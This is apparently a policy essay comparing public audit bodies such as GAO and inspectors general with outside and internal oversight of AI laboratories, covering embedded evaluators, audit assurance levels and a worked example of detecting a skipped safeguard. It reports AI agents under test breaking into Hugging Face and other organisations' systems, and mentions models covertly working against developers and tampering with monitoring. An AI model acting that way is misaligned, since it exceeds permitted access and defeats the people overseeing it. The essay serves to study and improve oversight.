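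The staff's cautious wording suggests they relied more on experience than on measurement. A better test would compare an inspector's findings early and late in a posting, and check whether a successor soon found serious problems the inspector had missed. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say whether five years, seven years or some other limit is best.

Inspectors take a long time to learn a nuclear plant, so a short posting removes them when they have just become useful, while a long one gives friendships more time to develop. Social restrictions cost less than relocating inspectors, but they may make employees less willing to mention problems informally, and hearing about problems this way is one of the main reasons for having a resident inspector.

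### Audit institutions in different countries

Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared national audit systems using data from up to 40 countries. They found no clear relationship between an SAI's independence, mandate, record of implementation or organisational model and the country's fiscal policy, government effectiveness or productivity. They did find that people perceived more corruption in countries with audit courts.

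The results don't justify the conclusion that supreme audit institutions (SAIs) are superfluous, a possibility raised in the title of an earlier version, *Supreme Audit Institutions: Supremely Superfluous?* (Blume and Voigt 2007). A comparison of 40 countries can easily miss a moderate effect, especially on productivity, which depends on far more than auditing. Some of the data on SAIs also came from a survey in the early 1990s, and the written rules it recorded may not have matched what governments did.

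The result for audit courts also needs careful interpretation. Countries with audit courts often share other legal and political traditions, many of them French, that could affect corruption. A country with serious corruption might also prefer an auditor that can penalise officials. Because the measure is perceived corruption, a court that exposes wrongdoing could make its country look more corrupt than one whose auditor stays quiet.

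*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because Brazil selected municipalities for audit at random. The federal government's audit agency, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), sent auditors to examine how local governments had used federal money. In a sample of 1,949 municipalities, those that the CGU had audited before later had 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face legal action.

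The CGU's auditors stayed for only two weeks, so they had very little time to become friendly with local officials. They were also recruited on merit, and Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, regard both features as a protection against capture. Mayors could neither choose nor pay the auditors. The audits helped remove corrupt politicians but did much less to change how local bureaucrats behaved. The only short-term improvement Ferrali and Kim found among the bureaucrats was in management practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities. Short visits by outsiders may be good at exposing theft but give auditors too little time to help an office run better.

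The Brazilian results are not evidence for putting auditors under the legislature. The CGU belongs to the federal executive, and its auditors were independent of the municipalities they examined but less independent of the federal government. The researchers also compared audited places with unaudited ones, rather than one kind of auditor with another.

### What carries over to GAO and inspectors general

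The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to the 30 IGs appointed by the heads of smaller federal entities. These IGs are better protected than the factory auditors were, because they have statutory duties to Congress and an agency head can't simply buy another report. But an agency head can still choose an IG who is unlikely to cause trouble. Having someone outside the agency choose the IG would make sense, and the results suggest also checking the IG's work independently.

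The IGs' current peer review is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where auditors knew that an engineer might soon repeat their measurements. GAO could do something similar by randomly selecting a few completed IG audits each year and repeating some of their tests. This would cost much less than moving the IGs to Congress. Checks of access logs and invoices would be easier to repeat than judgements about whether a programme is well designed, on which competent auditors can reasonably disagree.

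GAO does not have the same problem with most of the agencies it audits, because they do not choose its head or fund it. But the President nominates the Comptroller General, the Senate confirms the nominee and Congress sets GAO's budget, so GAO is in a weaker position when it reports on the White House or Congress.

The bank studies give some support to stationing GAO auditors at important agencies, and they are a warning against moving IGs' staff far from the people they oversee. But banks differ from agencies. A bank's shareholders can profit from extra risk, while a badly run agency may simply waste money, and less frequent visits by an auditor might miss that waste without increasing it.

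GAO could rotate resident auditors more easily than most IGs. It works across the whole government, so an auditor could spend five years at the Treasury and then move to another department without changing employer. An IG's office in a large department could rotate people between its bureaus, but a small office has nowhere to send them. Its best substitute may be to exchange staff with another IG, as long as visiting staff aren't assigned to audit their friends.

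Rotation would do little good if managers softened the auditors' findings, as they did at the New York Fed. A resident auditor needs a superior outside the agency who will answer the agency's complaints and let well-supported criticism stand. GAO's auditors already have such superiors. An IG's auditors depend on the IG for this, but the IG also has to keep a working relationship with the agency head.

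The bank and nuclear studies give much less guidance about overseers who can be dismissed by those they oversee. A bank cannot dismiss its federal examiner, and a power company cannot replace an NRC inspector who finds a fault. The benefits of closeness in those studies came from overseers whose jobs did not depend on the organisation they examined. We can't assume the same benefits from an IG whom the President or an agency head can remove.

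Blume and Voigt included independence in their comparison, but national averages are too crude to show how fear of dismissal affects an individual official. A more useful comparison would match GAO and IG audits of the same programme over the same period, then check which problems each office found and missed. The two audits of the Treasury's payment systems in 2026 come close, but the auditors were answering different questions. Even with many such pairs, researchers would have to separate an IG's reluctance to criticise from ordinary differences in what the two offices examine.

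## Who oversees AI laboratories now

AI laboratories choose most of their own overseers. Their employees do most of the safety testing, and outside researchers check that work by invitation, on terms they negotiate with each company. Government institutes in the UK and the US also test models by agreement. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

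Recent arguments have centred on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

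| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own safety staff | The laboratory | The laboratory | Whatever managers allow | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Investigators of the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI let them in | METR takes no money from AI companies | Material seen during six days on site | The investigators, subject to confidentiality | OpenAI |
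| Anthropic's first embedded evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's", details unsettled | Unsettled | Anthropic or the evaluator |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Agreed models, data and staff | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions | Most likely either side |
| UK and US government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to share | The government, within its agreement | Either side |
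| European Commission | EU law | The EU budget | Documents and, if needed, the model itself | The Commission, protecting trade secrets | EU legislators |

The embedded evaluators come closest to inspectors general, because they work inside the organisation and depend on its leaders, but they have no statutory duty to report to anyone outside it. The government institutes resemble a legislature's auditor in one respect, since a laboratory cannot dismiss their staff, but they belong to the executive and have no right to enter laboratories. The Hugging Face investigators and the Commission, which is a regulator, resemble neither.

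### Overseers on the company's payroll

Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews. Google DeepMind also has specialists who try to get past a model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming.

These employees can follow a model through its training and warn managers early. Like internal auditors in a British government department, they report only to the organisation that employs them. A laboratory can reassign a tester who keeps finding problems, or keep the results private.

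The company also writes most of the rules that its staff check. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. An internal auditor can check whether Anthropic follows its policy but cannot prevent the company from adopting a weaker one.

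OpenAI has another layer of oversight. A nonprofit controlled the company before its restructuring, and state attorneys general secured commitments about how safety decisions would be made afterwards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors those commitments, describes safety and security as the "narrow domain" in which the nonprofit kept total control. The nonprofit's board therefore resembles a company's audit committee, but it can also overrule managers.

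An attorney general can also take a company to court, which an auditor hired by a laboratory would be unlikely to do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong.

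### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI. They initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

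Three people could not read everything in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. By contrast, GAO's auditors spent 13 months examining DOGE's access to the Treasury payment systems.

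The investigators deserve credit for explaining these limits. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but its main criticism of the investigation is based on what the investigators themselves wrote.

METR was less financially dependent on OpenAI than many company auditors are on their clients. It takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could matter when METR judges Anthropic or one of its competitors, even if nobody pays for a particular result.

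The closest parallel in public audit is the National Audit Office's work at the BBC before 2017, when the auditor also had access by agreement and the BBC could withhold details of presenters' pay. OpenAI could similarly have declined to invite the investigators back after their first two days.

### What Anthropic promised and what it has arranged

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators, an arrangement much closer to permanent oversight. These evaluators come from outside organisations and work inside a laboratory with continuing access to its staff and systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic committed to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

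Amodei wanted these evaluators to test models, check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Of these tasks, checking safety commitments most resembles an inspector general's job.

Six days later Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises Faculty access comparable to an employee's, including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Either can also work with others, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

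Faculty's independence is open to question. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under those conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore has commercial reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

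Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules is stricter. According to The Decoder, it would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. Anthropic presents direct payment as a temporary measure and wants the money to come eventually from a pooled fund or the government. This defence is reasonable while no such fund exists, but Anthropic could have started with a firm that did less business with it.

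Control over publication is another weak point. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both laboratories were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms.

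If Anthropic applies its rule for new firms to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than an inspector general. An agency head cannot change the text of an inspector general's report.

In a separate review, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic as an invited evaluator. It concluded in November that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

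McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible, and the published conclusion was unflattering to Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do about a conclusion it strongly disputed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes what each will do.

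| Assessor | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access only to agreed staff and models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
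| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

These subjects are useful, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. But thezvi points out that none of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. For now, the studies OpenAI has commissioned cover its models and tests but leave out most of the company's own conduct.

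The assessors also have much less access than employees do. None can read OpenAI's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad.

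If an engineer who is not on the approved list wants to tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen, but it can publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An inspector general could hear the same complaint in confidence and then check the logs.

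Recent dismissals may make employees more cautious. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so remaining staff may worry about taking on a similar role even if OpenAI's account is correct.

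OpenAI has reason to want some restrictions, because an assessor could carry a valuable training method to a competitor. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once and having employees observe embedded teams. The bar would protect secrets with modest drawbacks, but employee observers would make it hard for anyone to speak candidly to an evaluator.

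OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, all of which any lasting system would need to cover.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but their agreement also lets Apollo explain publicly how redactions and other limits affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They are a valuable safeguard because readers learn that something is missing even if they cannot see what it is, much as they do from an auditor's qualified opinion.

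The pilot is a real improvement on six days of visits, but it falls well short of Altman's pledge. Its team must leave after four months, so it cannot provide the permanent oversight that Amodei described.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models from leading laboratories, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

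UK AISI has had some unusually close access under these terms. From May 2025 its staff tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on a weekly schedule, using non-public tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Frequent tests let a company fix a weakness and have the same people try again. In this role the testers are more like an IG who advises managers than an auditor who reviews money already spent.

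The institutes' staff don't depend on a laboratory for their pay or their next contract, which is an advantage over Faculty. But a laboratory could stop sharing models with them, and a government that wanted closer relations with AI companies could tell its institute to be less demanding. GAO and the NAO are outside the executive partly to avoid that kind of government pressure.

The timing of external testing also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because a laboratory's employees and agents may use a model for months before the public can.

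More access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the tested settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A financial auditor can compare an invoice with a bank statement, but an AI evaluator often has to predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Even an entirely independent evaluator may therefore be wrong.

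### What law and agreement require

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects serious risks across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to the source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

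These powers are stronger than GAO's, since GAO must ask a court to compel an agency and cannot fine it. The Commission also differs greatly from a typical independent auditor, because it can order changes as well as report on problems and is itself an executive body. The Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission's authority over models used only inside a laboratory is less certain.

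Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. This legal duty would keep a laboratory from cancelling its audits after a bad report, though it would not by itself prevent the laboratory from switching to a friendlier auditor.

Two California bills addressed AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers who obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A register can help exclude dishonest auditors, but a company can still get an easy audit if even one registered auditor is lenient.

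**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which demands much less than Altman's promise of employee-like access.

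The sponsors of H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would create a national system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An independent organisation would have to judge whether the largest companies' safety protocols were rigorous enough. OpenAI supports that requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

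The bill would license competing verification organisations and let the government revoke the licences of those that do poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model. Competition could encourage better testing methods, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers, as factories did in Gujarat, where the regulator could also withdraw an auditor's certificate. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

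H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026, is still a proposal, so no laboratory has to follow it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether GAO or the NAO could audit a laboratory today

Neither office could conduct a general audit of a laboratory without the laboratory's consent. Both exist to check how public money is spent, and they do not have authority over a private company just because its products are dangerous. GAO could write to OpenAI with questions, but OpenAI could ignore the letter, as Tesla did when GAO asked about Elon Musk's position in DOGE.

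Government contracts give GAO limited access to AI laboratories' records. Larger federal contracts, except those awarded by sealed bids, generally let GAO examine the contractor's records that directly concern the contract. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million normally give GAO a right of access, though some companies that have not recently accepted government audits are exempt.

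GAO could use that kind of right to ask what the Defense Department paid for and whether the department received it. It would have much more trouble demanding records of how OpenAI supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless it could connect those records to the agreement. Grants work much the same way, because the auditor has a right to examine how the grant was used, but not everything the recipient does.

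The NAO's rights over contractors and grant recipients are similarly limited. The UK government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these were statements of cooperation and gave the NAO no right to inspect either company.

Both offices can, however, audit the government bodies that deal with laboratories. The NAO could examine whether UK AISI gives value for money, and GAO could examine CAISI. GAO's right to agency records would also cover documents that a laboratory had given to CAISI, although GAO would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Congress could then learn whether the government's testers were asking good questions, even if GAO never entered a laboratory. But in 2026 GAO's leaders named the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, as one of the especially uncooperative agencies.

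The NAO and GAO have so far reported more on how governments use AI than on how they oversee the companies that make it. The NAO reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey were already using AI. GAO reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 large agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their lists of AI uses. These audits required knowledge of procurement, data and management, which both offices have plenty of. To judge whether a laboratory could control its most capable model, they would also need specialists who could test such models, and most of those specialists now work for the laboratories or for the small organisations that evaluate them.

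## Combining inside and outside oversight of an AI laboratory

A laboratory's own staff see most of what happens there, while outside evaluators see less but can speak more freely. Inspectors general and GAO differ in much the same way, and each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A laboratory could also use both kinds of oversight, with some changes.

### What does not carry over from government

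Agency officials take GAO seriously partly because it reports to Congress, which sets their budgets. An AI laboratory gets its money from investors and customers rather than a legislature, and they may not mind a risk that falls mostly on other people. The nearest substitute for Congress is the board of directors, which can replace the chief executive. But Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important facts from them. After an outcry, some of those directors had to resign.

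Secrecy is also easier to justify at a laboratory, because its training methods are its own property and some of its safety findings would help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for showing evaluators information that the company will not publish. Readers then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

Laboratories also make decisions faster than auditors usually work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. GAO spent 13 months reviewing DOGE's access to the Treasury payment systems, long enough for three releases at that pace.

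Even people with all the records can be slow to notice a problem. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, but only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted it to check. Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that no independent institution would have discovered either company's incidents if the company had kept quiet. Their argument is more convincing for Anthropic's incidents than for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity itself. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed outside verifiers.

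### Residents, internal auditors and outside auditors

Supporters of permanent on-site oversight want the US government to secure a place for outside evaluators inside each leading laboratory. A few evaluators would always be there to read internal messages and logs, ask executives for interviews and investigate incidents. They would watch the company as well as its models mainly because a dangerous mistake can begin with a decision about how to set up a training run. Apollo Research gives the similar example that a model's risk depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.

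The government could send its own officials, but it has few specialists, and several departments are competing to run AI policy. Expertise built up in one department could go to waste if another took over. Keeping officials permanently inside private companies would also give the executive branch a worrying amount of influence over those companies. Laboratory staff already know the outside evaluators and may talk to them more openly than to officials. The quickest version of this plan needs only White House pressure on the companies and no new law, so a president who lost interest could end it just as quickly.

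Schuett would start with the company's own staff, using an internal audit team that checks whether the laboratory's risk management works and reports to the board, not to senior executives. The team could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety policy. If a manager threatened to fire an engineer for opposing a release, the engineer could go to this team, which would take the matter to the board without letting sensitive information out of the company. When Schuett wrote, he could not find public information showing that any leading developer had such a team.

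Internal audit would give directors a second source of information, but the public would learn nothing if the directors sided with the executives. Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with employees, an outside firm, or a mix of the two, called co-sourcing. They favour keeping an employee in charge who can bring in outside specialists and withhold the most sensitive material from them. As an example, they cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mostly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the underlying evidence directly.

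In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit too dependent on the company to be credible on its own. They want outside auditors to check companies' safety and security claims against non-public information, and they define four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust the result. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
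|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | Problems in areas they did not sample, or secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company continuously for years, with full access | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
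| 4 | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They think level 3 would be very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. A level 1 auditor could read a policy that required a safety check and never learn that staff had skipped the check.

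### A safeguard skipped before a training run

Suppose a laboratory requires an engineer to confirm, before each large training run, that the model cannot reach the internet. One Friday the engineer is ill and the run is already late. A manager starts it anyway and marks the check as "deferred" in the launch log. The chance that someone outside the laboratory finds out depends on two things:

*chance of disclosure = chance of seeing the problem × chance of reporting it once seen*

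Schuett explains that misconduct is hard to detect because outsiders cannot easily observe it and insiders may stay silent out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. Nobody has measured the two chances at a laboratory, so the values below are invented to show how they interact.

The laboratory's internal audit office reads the launch log every week and would notice such an entry with probability 0.8. The head of the office answers to people who want the run to continue, and would report a noticed problem outside the company with probability only 0.4. The chance of disclosure is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

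An independent outside auditor examines a random 60 of the laboratory's 200 training runs each year. It would spot the missing check in any run it examined, so its chance of seeing the problem is 0.3. It would report nine out of ten problems it saw, so its chance of reporting this one is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The run might also have finished long before the auditor examined it.

If the laboratory has both overseers but they never speak to each other, the chance that both fail to disclose the problem is 0.68 × 0.73, or about 0.50. The chance that at least one discloses it is therefore also about 0.50.

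Now suppose the two offices are linked, so that the inside office's evidence goes to the outside auditor without anyone's permission. The inside office notices the entry and the outside auditor decides whether to report it, so the chance of disclosure rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The auditor could ask the manager about the deferred check within days, while someone can still stop the run.

Sending the head of internal audit's files to the outside auditor by default is an improvement because it spares her a hard decision. If she has to choose whether to report her employer, she may lose her job for doing so. When the files go by default, managers have less reason to blame her.

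| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Inside office alone | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Outside auditor alone | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Both, working separately | 1 − (0.68 × 0.73) | 0.50 |
| Linked pair | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Linked pair, laboratory blocks half the transfers | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Linked pair, shared records hide a quarter of cases | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
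| Linked pair with both faults | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.27 |

If the laboratory can block half the transfers, the linked pair does little better than the inside office alone. The outside auditor might still find the problem through its own sampling. Counting those discoveries raises the figure from 0.36 to about 0.52, hardly better than two separate overseers. A real laboratory would also be most likely to block the transfers that embarrassed it most. According to thezvi, OpenAI has some power of this kind over what Apollo publishes from its conversations with staff.

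Shared records cause a different failure. If the manager marks the check as "done" instead of "deferred", everyone who relies on the launch log will be misled. If this happens in a quarter of cases, the chance of disclosure falls to 0.54, however honest the two overseers are. The outside auditor therefore needs evidence that the launch team did not write. For example, it could compare the log with network traffic or try to reach the internet from the training system. Brundage and colleagues also suggest tracking how a company uses its computing power, which could reveal a training run missing from the log.

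Linking the two overseers could also make staff less open with the inside office. An engineer who knows that every conversation will reach an outside organisation may stop mentioning problems. If the inside office's chance of seeing the problem fell from 0.8 to 0.56, the linked pair would be no better than the two separate overseers. This is a good reason to transfer records and serious findings automatically but keep ordinary advice private.

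Resident evaluators with employee-like access are another way to improve on the ordinary outside auditor. If working inside the laboratory doubled the auditor's chance of seeing the problem from 0.3 to 0.6, and its chance of reporting the problem stayed at 0.9, the chance of disclosure would rise from 0.27 to 0.54. But if friendship with the staff also reduced the chance of reporting to 0.5, the chance of disclosure would be only 0.30.

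### Objections to both kinds of overseer

Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and regards outside auditors as a necessary complement. Outside auditors can be captured too, and this does more damage in a linked pair because all the evidence passes through the outside auditor. If the outside auditor's chance of reporting a problem fell to 0.5, the chance of disclosure would be 0.40 with a linked pair and 0.42 with two separate overseers. The inside office should therefore keep its own right to go to a regulator.

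Supporters of resident evaluators reply that the risk of capture is greatest now, while a laboratory can decline to invite an evaluator back. They argue that a legal mandate would let evaluators be tougher. The studies of bank and nuclear inspectors partly support this, because those inspectors did not depend on their hosts for their jobs. But a mandate would not stop an evaluator from hoping to work for the laboratory later.

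Giving outsiders access to a laboratory's systems raises the risk of leaks, because any of them could lose or sell a secret. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could be used to cause the kind of harm that oversight is meant to prevent. Gomez and colleagues conclude that outsourcing all internal audit to a firm requires the widest sharing of sensitive information.

Most evidence of a skipped safeguard is much less sensitive than a model's weights. The outside auditor needs to know which run started, when, who approved it and which check was missing, but not the training method. For more sensitive questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Companies planning a merger similarly use "clean teams", who may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could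 create a conflict of interest. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but do not remove it, and a laboratory's own employees can also leak secrets.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, with METR publishing the results of its risk assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that people with this access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up with them.

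If the two offices were linked, the inside office could sort through most of the material first, leaving the outside auditor less to review. The auditor would still need to sample what the inside office had set aside, because that office could hide a problem by calling it minor. Both offices would compete for the same few qualified people. Schuett suggests training experienced auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently left a laboratory work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit.

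Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions whether private auditors are the right choice. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to carry out themselves, but there are only about five leading US laboratories. Government assessors might be quicker to set up, and the laboratories would not pay them. The government would still have to hire from the same small group of experts, many of whom Khan expects to move between the laboratories and the government.

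**Cost and delay.** Even a level 3 audit would be cheap for Anthropic, which expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Staff time and delays may matter more. Schuett thinks internal auditors could have delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 by weeks or months if they had found serious flaws in the company's risk assessment. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's shares after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example concerns embarrassing errors, and a company may still profit from releasing a dangerous model early.

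**Protecting large firms from competition.** Khan compares audit requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it is about to compete with the leading laboratories. Whether the requirements protect the public or the established firms depends on which companies they cover and who pays. A $500,000 fee means little to OpenAI but could seriously burden a company with 30 employees. Fees could rise with a company's revenue or computing power, and smaller developers could start with a level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that voluntary audits are also unfair, because careful companies would pay for them while careless ones would not.

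### Terms for a linked pair

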